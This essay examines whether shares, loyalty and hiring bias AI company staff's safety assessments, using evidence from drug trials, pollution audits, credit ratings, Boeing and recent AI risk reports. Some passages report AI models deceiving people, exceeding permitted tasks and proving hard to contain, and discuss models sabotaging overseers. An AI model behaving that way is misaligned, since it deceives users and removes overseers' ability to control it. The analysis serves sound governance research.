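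The same could happen to a safety team. It might accept a test that lacks one important technique because the launch is close and the model is probably harmless. That test then becomes the precedent for the next model. When a later model gives a worrying result, the team can truthfully call the test unreliable, though it has known this for some time. Each model that causes no visible harm also makes the last decision look better than it may have been.

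The auditor's story is a hypothesis, and nobody has followed individual auditors through those four years to confirm it. Standards may also loosen for good reasons, as people learn that an early threshold was too cautious. It helps to ask whether the team would have accepted today's standard at the start, and whether it ever tightens a standard when that is inconvenient.

Moore and colleagues identify two features of auditing that make it easier to slide into biased judgement, and both exist in AI companies. Auditors mostly approve or reject accounts the client has drawn up, and people accept someone else's self-serving proposal more readily than they make one themselves. Reviewers of a Risk Report likewise start from a draft that argues for a conclusion. Auditors also answer to people whose wishes they know, which encourages them to find reasons for what those people want. People are more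 self-critical when they have to justify themselves to a respected expert whose views they can't guess. By that reasoning, an assessor should write for a reader who hasn't yet said whether the model should launch.

### Causes that would remain without shares

If a company paid its assessors entirely in cash, they would have one less reason to want a reassuring answer. Several other reasons would remain, including one that doesn't require motivated reasoning.

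A company may hire people who already think that its work is safe enough. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on an online forum, makes this point with a toy example that is easy to extend. If the true chance of a disaster is 10%, qualified people's estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and only those who put it below 8% are willing to take the job, the average estimate among staff is 4%. The company's assessments will be too optimistic even though nobody has changed their mind or favoured their own interests, and taking away everyone's shares would not change the average.

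An OpenAI employee who comments on the post as leogao calls selective hiring "very real". The employee says that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often leave, largely because of stress. This is one person's impression of one company. A developer with a reputation for caution might attract more people who worry about extinction, though the most worried may still stay away.

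Belief in the mission, like a pledge of shares to charity, gives people an unselfish reason to hope the new model can be sold. Another commenter notes that employees often think their company's survival makes the world safer, because a less careful rival would take its place. This may be true of some companies, but the commenter finds it worrying that people at so many companies believe it, since they can't all work for the most responsible one.

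Loyalty can bias judgement even when the tie is weak. In the follow-up experiment by Moore and colleagues, some advisers never met their clients, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. The closeness of the tie had no significant effect on the bias, though the advisers who never met their clients were somewhat less biased. An assessor who has worked beside a model's builders for years may hope that their work turns out well, even if she owns no shares.

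Fear for one's job works differently because it first changes what people say, not what they think. An assessor who softens a report to keep her manager happy knows she has softened it. But people tend to bring their private beliefs into line with what they have said in public, so after defending the softer version in a few meetings, she may come to believe it. Moore and colleagues think this tendency may explain part of what they found. Dismissal may not be the main threat. Leogao writes that OpenAI rarely fires people for caring about extinction risk, and that most of those who leave feel sidelined or unhappy. People get promotions and resources for work that is obviously useful to the company.

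Leogao also guesses that many senior people at OpenAI are no longer driven by money. If so, shares could have little influence on the people with the most say. But shares could just as well add to other pressures, since an employee with $6 million in stock usually also has loyalty to colleagues, belief in the mission and a career to protect. No experiment has separated these causes inside an AI company, so an optimistic assessment isn't evidence of the effect of shares in particular, and paying staff in cash instead can't be expected to fix the problem.

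### Whether real assessors would behave this way

Laboratory stakes of a few dollars are far smaller than $6 million in shares, but larger stakes don't necessarily cause more bias, because they can also make people more careful. Kunda points out that people can think carefully and still be biased, and the participants who disliked the caffeine findings had examined them in some depth. The experiments support the claim that a stake can shift an honest judgement, but they don't measure how the shift changes with the size of the stake. Field studies of paid assessors are a better guide to that.

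Professional norms protect against bias less than they seem to, because the auditors and forensic experts had them too. Murrie said in *Bias in the courtroom* (Medical Xpress, 2013) that most people in the field "really do try to be objective". A code of ethics can stop an assessor from deliberately misleading others, but it is less effective against an error she can't see.

Reputation and the law may do more to limit bias. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that none of the participants in these experiments faced punishment for a bad judgement. In *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, Nelson (2006) argued that the earlier account of moral seduction gave too little weight to recent reforms, which had changed the incentives of auditors and their clients, and called for more research. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in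 auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. They worried that an unhappy client is an immediate and certain problem for an auditor, while a lawsuit is distant and may never come.

Fear of embarrassment should keep assessors honest about an AI model's everyday abilities, but it probably gives much less protection where a mistake would do the most harm. If a developer wrongly reports that a model is bad at a common task, thousands of users can discover the mistake within days. But evidence against a mistaken conclusion that the model would never sabotage its overseers may take years to appear, or may come in the form of a disaster.

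### Reasons to overstate danger

Safety researchers also have some interests that give them a reason to find danger. A team that studies a danger has a better claim to staff and computing power if the danger is real. A researcher who has predicted for years that models will deceive people would like to be right, and an experiment in which a model deceives someone gets more attention than one in which nothing happens. Nonprofit evaluators may depend on donors who are already worried. The habits Kunda describes could then work in reverse, with the assessor rerunning the reassuring tests and accepting the alarming ones.

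In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn that independent AI evaluation is exposed to both "industry and ideological capture". They want evaluators to apply criteria set by lawmakers rather than decide for themselves which risks call for regulation. They also think current plans focus too much on catastrophes and neglect everyday harms. They don't measure either kind of capture, so their warning doesn't show which is stronger.

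In the valuation experiments, the two biases nearly cancelled out. The average of $17.6 million and $9.8 million is $13.7 million, and the average from the follow-up experiment is $13.9 million, both close to the experts' $14 million. But the experimenters had assigned equal numbers of people to each side. A developer's own assessors are almost all in a position like that of the seller's side, so averaging their opinions would not remove their shared bias.

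The same person can feel both pressures. Someone who leads a team that tests for sabotage would gain standing from a worrying result, but would lose money if that result stopped the launch. She might find it easiest to believe in a danger serious enough to justify her team's work but mild enough for the company to release the model. No experiment has tested this, and outsiders would find it hard to spot, because a report that admits to some danger looks candid.

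## What happened in other fields when assessors had a stake

Assessors in medicine, environmental inspection, finance and aviation have had fees and careers at stake for decades. Researchers have sometimes checked these assessors' judgements against better evidence, which gives some idea of how large the errors get outside a laboratory.

### Drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined whether this affects the results. The review gathered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

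Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to find the same. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). For side effects the ratio was 1.37, but it came from only four papers, and the interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

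The Cochrane reviewers found no sign that companies got these results by running sloppy trials. Sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients randomly, concealing the assignments in advance, following patients up and reporting the planned outcomes. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

These standard checks cover how well a study answers its question, but a sponsor can gain an advantage by choosing the question. If a company tested its new painkiller against a weak dose of an old one, the new drug would win even in a randomized, blinded and fully reported trial. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the framing of questions as one way a sponsor can influence a study, along with design, conduct, analysis, selective reporting and "spin"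 in the conclusions.

METR's complaints about Anthropic's staff survey, such as its coarse answer options, were also mostly about design. An outside reviewer who checks only whether a developer ran its tests properly would miss design problems.

The main weakness of the medical evidence is that nobody assigned sponsors to drugs at random. Companies may pay mostly for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case their results should be better even without bias. The reviewers nevertheless concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, though they rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for the studies' conclusions.

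In sponsored studies, the conclusions matched the results less often than in other studies (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Promising drugs can't easily explain this, because a better drug should improve both the results and the conclusions. The mismatch suggests that some authors described their data too favorably. However, only six papers measured this, and the interval comes close to 1, which would mean no difference.

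More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. They also favoured the sponsor in 91% of trials with at least one industry author, compared with 79% of trials with none. All four percentages are high partly because trials that find an effective treatment probably attract more citations.

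### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing an assessor's incentives changes the assessments comes from Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, that tested a different arrangement on 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the factories to the new system and left the rest on the old one.

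The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer look for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900, whatever they reported. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than proper measurements usually cost.
3. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
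4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked them. With re-checks alone, factories would still choose which auditors to hire, so auditors would still want a reputation for leniency.

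Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-check some factories that were still under the old system. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93% of those factories were within the legal limit, but the re-checks found that 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was complying.

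The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new system's incentives, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

The new system also led factories to pollute less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest sites, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Part of the 0.21 estimate comes from a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

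Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped under the new system just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But that comparison wasn't randomized, since every auditor in the scheme became eligible at once.

The Gujarat auditors also differ from an honest assessor who holds shares, because many of them probably knew their reports were false. They charged too little to have taken all the measurements. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about corrupt reporting but weaker evidence about motivated reasoning. A bonus for accuracy gives a liar a reason to stop lying, but it may not change the report of someone who sincerely misjudges the evidence, since she already believes she is accurate. Re-checks could show her the error, though similar feedback did little to change how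 the forensic experts saw themselves.

### Credit ratings before the financial crisis

Credit rating agencies are a closer parallel to honest experts using their discretion. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is an investment built from a pool of loans or bonds. Its issuer divides it into slices, and the slice with the first claim on the income may earn the top rating, AAA. Issuers paid the agencies for ratings and wanted the AAA slice to be large, because investors pay more for safer debt. If an agency and the bank arranging the deal couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

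*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency. The agency's mathematical model calculated how much of each CDO deserved an AAA rating, but its analysts could change that figure. If they had only been correcting random flaws in the model, we would expect them to raise the figure about as often as they lowered it.

In a 2009 draft of the paper, Griffin and Tang found that 84% of the adjustments enlarged the AAA slice. On average, the adjustments moved an extra 12.1% of the CDO into that slice. They were largest where the model calculated the smallest AAA slices. In the bottom fifth of CDOs by that measure, the analysts added 26.8 percentage points to the model's 42.6%, while in the top fifth they added almost nothing.

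Griffin and Tang checked whether the analysts were adjusting for something the model left out, such as a skilled manager or insurance against losses, and found that neither explained the adjustments. The agency also later downgraded CDOs with large adjustments more than the others. If the analysts had been using real knowledge, the two groups should have performed about equally well.

The agency was also lax about its own standard. Fewer than 2% of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met its published default-risk limit for that rating, and over 90% met only the limit for the rating below. This laxness increased the AAA slices by about 2.7% of each CDO, less than the analysts' adjustments did.

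The bias in credit ratings did not require dishonesty. The president of Standard & Poor's, one of the three big rating agencies, told Congress in 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. Griffin and Tang thought this seemed correct, since regulators had examined over two million emails and found little besides a few embarrassing ones. The bias became visible only when someone compared hundreds of decisions with a fixed rule. A search for incriminating messages at an AI company could also find little, even if the company's safety assessments were badly skewed.

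The study has no comparison group of analysts without the conflict, so the analysts may have been too optimistic for other reasons, as many people were about housing at the time. Duflo and colleagues mention two other studies that help with this. In one, an agency's surveillance team, which monitored CDOs after their sale, judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that had rated them. The other compared an agency that issuers paid with one that investors paid. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as we would expect if the fees mattered.

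### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

Aviation offers the closest match to AI companies assessing their own models. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on employees of Boeing and other manufacturers to do some of its reviews (Fortune, 2024). Boeing pays the Boeing employees who do this work and decides their raises, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they check a design.

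In November 2016, while seeking approval for its new 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed these employees about pressure from the company. A whistleblower later gave the survey to Congress. DeFazio and Larsen, the Democratic chairs who led the congressional investigation, reported that 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading triggered new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the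 FAA.

The report also concluded that letting Boeing staff act for the FAA created "inherent conflicts of interest" (quoted in AirInsight). In several instances, these employees failed to give the FAA important information. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes. At least part of the failure therefore came after an employee had noticed a possible danger. An AI company could have the same problem if its assessors judged a model correctly but their warnings went no further than their managers.

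The report mentions Boeing's share price in connection with the factory, not with certification. In 2018, some workers asked managers about pausing production to catch up on half-finished aircraft. According to a Seattle Times account in the report, managers refused because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the company's stock price. The committee had no evidence that the production problems a former manager had raised contributed to either crash.

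The pressure on certifying staff may have continued after the crashes. The FAA wrote to Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020 while investigating possible undue pressure, according to Claims Journal (2020). Boeing then reorganised the unit. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (February 2024), which Congress had ordered, drew on over 250 interviews and seven surveys. It found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

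Some employees told the panel that managers had treated them differently or reassigned them, as CNN's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024) reports. Others had missed an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation. The FAA confirmed in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

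This is good evidence that staff felt pressure, but it doesn't measure bias. Nobody gave the same designs to Boeing's certifiers and the FAA's own engineers and compared their answers. The survey recorded what people perceived, and the congressional staff already knew the outcome when they looked for its causes. The employees complained about managers, raises and assignments, which fits the earlier estimate that an assessor at an AI company could lose far more from losing her job than from a fall in the share price.

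### How closely these cases match AI

| Field | Who pays the assessor | How measurable the truth is | How soon errors come to light | The assessor's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Often the drug's maker | Fairly measurable, with more trials | Often after years | Research funding, or a salary for company authors |
| Gujarat audits (old system) | The factory | Very measurable | Within weeks, if someone re-checks | A fee and repeat business |
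| Credit ratings | The issuer | Hard for one CDO, easier for hundreds | Sometimes only in a downturn, years later | A fee to the agency |
| Boeing certification | Boeing | Partly measurable, but dependent on assumptions about pilots | 19 months from approval to the first crash | A salary and career |
| AI company staff | The developer | Measurable for some abilities, very hard for a model's intentions | From days to years, or only in a disaster | A salary and career, usually with shares |

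The main gap in the evidence is that none of the four cases isolates the effect of owning shares, which create different incentives from fees. An auditor in Gujarat could lose a client simply because the client disliked the report, but an AI company's share price will probably not move unless a finding delays a model or alarms investors. Shares may therefore matter little for minor findings but a great deal for the few that could stop a launch. The evidence on fees applies better to outside evaluators who depend on developers for contracts.

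An AI developer also can't take a model to a rival team of employees if it dislikes the first team's answer, whereas a bank that disliked a rating could go to another agency. But the developer can choose whom to survey and which tests to run, so the drug trials are probably a better guide to how a preference for a particular result would affect its assessments.

The Gujarat reform worked because a second team could measure emissions from the same chimney and get nearly the right answer. A second team of biologists could likewise recount the errors in a virology plan. But if two teams disagree about whether a model would sabotage its overseers, there may be no measurement that settles who was right, and so no fair way to pay either team for accuracy.

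The Boeing case is most like AI in that the company's own employees assess safety, but aviation has much stronger outside checks. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, and independent investigators examine every major crash. Boeing's certifiers had a formal duty to the regulator, while an AI company's assessors mostly answer only to the company. But Boeing's rules didn't prevent pressure on its certifiers, so a similar duty for AI staff might not be enough.

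An average of these cases would be a poor guide to AI. Credit ratings and Boeing attracted attention because something had gone terribly wrong, while cases in which conflicted assessors got the answer right rarely lead to congressional reports. The Cochrane review is less affected by this selection problem because it covers both successful and unsuccessful drugs. Its effects are moderate, but large enough to matter when an assessment is a close call.

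Griffin and Tang's method could in principle work for AI. For each model, researchers would compare the verdict implied by the company's written rules with the verdict the company reached, then check whether the differences mostly favoured release. They would have far fewer cases than Griffin and Tang's 916, and the rules would have to be clear enough to imply a verdict.

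## What the record of AI companies shows

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares safety assessments by people who own shares in an AI company with assessments by people who don't. The direct evidence is a few cases, and each has more than one plausible explanation.

The closest thing to a comparison between people who profit from AI and people who don't is a survey by METR (2026), which asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and METR's own staff gave lower answers. That may be because they don't profit from AI, but they also knew from METR's earlier research that people answer such questions inaccurately. The survey also asked about AI's usefulness rather than its danger.

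### Whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic

The closest case concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company can cross by doubling the pace of AI progress. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) explains that this means two years' worth of progress in one year, a higher bar than doubling each researcher's output. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

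Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered the models the company had by 15 July. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

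METR read the private version during an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. Using the company's figures, it calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These views are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR, like those at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

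METR also estimated the speed-up as of October, and its figures show how much room there was for disagreement:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, for July | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private report, for July | 1.97 |
| METR's main benchmark analysis, for the period after October 2025 | About 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
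| The benchmark analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team, for October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the estimate of 1.4, and Brinsa gives most of the others. METR's team judged subjectively that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October. Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus on AI's share.

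Soon afterwards, Anthropic changed its position and announced, in a 10 November filing for its public offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. The system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold but described this assessment as uncertain.

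### Why the public version sounded more reassuring

The public sentence may have been the best short summary. The number 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic suspected that even its central estimate was too high. A doubling would also not have been enough unless automation had contributed a large part of it, and Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the faster progress of 2025. But it thought its models were a key reason the faster trend had continued.

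Secrecy is another possible reason. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the company's redactions to METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. A similar concern could have led Anthropic to keep exact figures out of its own public report. But the remark that the company might plausibly have exceeded a factor of 2 would help a rival very little, so secrecy is a better explanation for leaving out the figures than for leaving out the doubt.

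The evidence was also ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the redacted evidence as having several plausible interpretations, and reports significant uncertainty among researchers on both sides. People with no shares can disagree about such evidence. In July, METR's Kwa (2026) argued, based on how much code Anthropic was producing, that AI had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, and noted that others at METR disagreed.

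The explanation based on financial interest is that somebody preferred a sentence that kept Anthropic below its own threshold. McCandlish, the officer who oversees these assessments, is a co-founder and so has a holding like the largest one in the earlier table of hypothetical losses. Anthropic published the report about ten weeks before it filed publicly for its offering. METR (2026) had also found errors that made the previous Risk Report too reassuring. Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it.

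Shareholders may not have had much to gain from the softer wording, though. Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training models. Zinner says the company's plans for that point include recording all critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour in the records, and testing its models' alignment more thoroughly. These measures would cost something, but probably far less than a long delay. Investors might also see faster research as good news.

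The November filing doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations. If money had made Anthropic reluctant to cross the threshold in August, it seems strange that the company would announce the crossing eight days before pricing its shares. But securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so a company has more reason to admit risks in a prospectus than in a voluntary report. METR had also published its findings five days before the filing.

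Anthropic wrote in the private version that it might be over the line, but left this doubt out of the public one. An assessor who had convinced herself that the model was safe would not have had that doubt. The difference between the two versions is therefore evidence about how frank Anthropic was with the public, and only weak evidence that shares had affected its judgment. To find motivated reasoning, we would have to show that the private estimate was too low. METR's figure of 1.97 can't show that, because METR calculated it from Anthropic's own figures.

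METR doesn't pay its researchers in Anthropic shares, yet they mostly leaned toward the same conclusion as Anthropic's researchers. This is evidence against a large bias in the underlying judgement. But the comparison is imperfect, because METR's researchers relied on data that Anthropic chose to share and had read its argument before forming their own view. Some evaluators may also have other ties to developers, such as hoping to work for one.

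*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who went further than the review did. She interpreted METR's report and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already crossed the threshold. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Cotra was writing in November, when she had the October findings, so her view doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about July.

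Mowshowitz also points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People inside the companies had been warning for some time that research was accelerating. At least some outsiders without shares had underestimated the speed-up by more than the insiders had. But the outsiders also had much less data, so the comparison is little help in predicting what either group would conclude from the same evidence.

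### The shelved model and the alarmed staff

OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

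OpenAI gave up a launch because of an unwelcome finding in a safety test by its own staff, many of whom own shares in the company. This is evidence against the view that equity makes internal safety tests worthless.

The case is weaker evidence against a moderate bias. Suppose that owning shares lowers an assessor's estimate of the chance that a model is unsafe by ten percentage points, and that the company withholds any model above 50%. An estimate that should be 90% becomes 80%, and the company still withholds the model, but an estimate that should be 55% becomes 45%, and the company releases it. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed by a wide margin, OpenAI would have shelved it with or without the bias. Close calls are more informative, so the dispute over 1.97 deserves more attention than its size suggests.

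OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its permissions, and a company that sells one may lose their trust. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A finding that the model could help someone design a weapon would be a harder test, because most customers would never notice the problem.

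Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have expressed alarm despite owning shares in them. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, described growing worry inside the industry in September, after the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew attention to AI safety. On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios (November 2026) reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

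By the time the story appeared, Anthropic's staff could have sold at most a tenth of their stock, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price. Investors also had little reason to welcome a report that the company's best models are hard to control. Evidently, people with millions of dollars in shares can still see danger and tell a journalist about it.

But the story gives no count beyond "many", and people who talk to journalists aren't a random sample of staff. It also doesn't show whether the same employees would have been just as worried, or worried sooner, if they had held no shares. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. These answers suggest that both companies would publicly accept concerns close to those of their staff, so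 employees may have risked less by voicing them than they would have at a company that denied any problem.

### The staff letter of November 2023

People who suspect that money drives AI staff often cite an episode at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. He returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

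Employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many of the people who signed therefore stood to lose a lot of money if he did not return, and at least some of them probably thought about that.

Employees also had other reasons to sign. The board had barely explained itself, the company looked close to collapse, and colleagues could see who had signed. Some signers had presumably joined too recently to have shares to sell. If such recent hires signed less often than employees with large vested holdings, that would be some evidence that the money mattered. But around nine in ten employees signed, so there was little variation for money or anything else to explain.

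The letter was not a safety assessment either, since its signers were judging the board's conduct rather than whether a model was dangerous. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Safety was not wholly irrelevant, because Helen Toner, a director who voted for the dismissal, later complained that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Still, the episode is better evidence about employees' power than about bias. Employees with a common financial interest can force out a board, which matters for any plan that relies on a board to overrule them.

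### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest example of equity affecting what people say about safety comes from May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. If they refused to sign, they could lose equity that had already vested, which most of them had thought was theirs.

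Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, and later estimated that the equity this put at risk was about 85% of his family's net worth.

After Piper's report, Altman apologised and wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the condition, told former employees they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise. Refusing to sign therefore cost Kokotajlo far less than expected, though Kokotajlo could not have known that at the time.

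None of this is evidence that equity changed anyone's beliefs about the danger. The agreement took effect as people left, after they had made their judgements, and it applied equally to those who thought OpenAI reckless and those who thought it too timid. The company stood to gain the silence of people who signed, but they could remain privately certain that its models were dangerous.

That silence can still mislead everyone else, even if every assessment these former employees wrote while they worked at the company was accurate. Suppose twenty people leave a company, ten of them worried about safety, and nine of those ten sign. The public hears from one critic and may conclude that about 5% of those who left were worried, when the true figure is 50%.

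A company can end this kind of pressure by changing a contract, as OpenAI did within days of the report. But if owning shares makes a model look safer to an assessor, that effect will continue under the new contract, because it doesn't depend on threats.

### How to test for bias directly

The most direct way to test for bias would be to give the same evidence to people with and without shares. Researchers would collect the test results for several past models, remove the models' names and the official verdicts, and ask each person to estimate the probability that each model had crossed a given threshold. The assessors would work separately, and whoever analysed their estimates would not know which of them owned shares.

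The study would need more people than one might think. The usual calculation starts with the size of the difference that researchers want to detect, measured in standard deviations and written as *d*. A medium effect is half a standard deviation. If assessors' estimates typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points, that is a gap of 10 points between the groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's "power") at the customary 5% significance level, each group needs approximately

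n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With d = 0.5, the formula gives about 63, and a small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation raises this to 64 per group, or 128 altogether.

Detecting a difference of 0.85 standard deviations, the largest among the forensic experts, would take only about 23 people per group, while detecting a small effect of 0.2 would take nearly 400. If Anthropic had split its sixteen survey respondents evenly into groups with large and small holdings, it could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about 1.5 standard deviations, so a null result would have been almost no evidence against bias.

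A study would need fewer people if each scored several models, but the reduction is limited because a lenient assessor tends to be lenient every time. If half the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people, having each person score ten models would reduce the number needed per group from 64 to about 36. Anthropic has thousands of employees, so finding enough qualified people with no stake in any developer would be harder than finding enough staff.

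A gap between the two groups could still have causes other than shares. Employees know more about their own models, and the company may have hired people who were already optimistic. To control for general optimism, researchers could have staff at two companies assess both companies' models, this time with the names attached. Suppose Anthropic's staff put the risk at 30% for Anthropic's model and 40% for OpenAI's, while OpenAI's staff put it at 40% for Anthropic's and 30% for OpenAI's. Each group rates its own model as safer, even though the groups are equally optimistic overall and the two models receive the same average estimate. But loyalty or better knowledge of one's own model could also produce this pattern.

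To isolate the effect of ownership, researchers would have to assign it at random. They could recruit 128 outside experts and give half of them $5,000 of a listed AI developer's shares to hold for a year, and the other half $5,000 in a fund that owns no AI companies. Because Anthropic is listed, this is practical for a company that does little besides AI. A difference between the two groups' safety assessments would be strong evidence that merely owning shares can shift an assessment. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, since many employees hold much more than $5,000 and the experts' assessments would not affect the share price.

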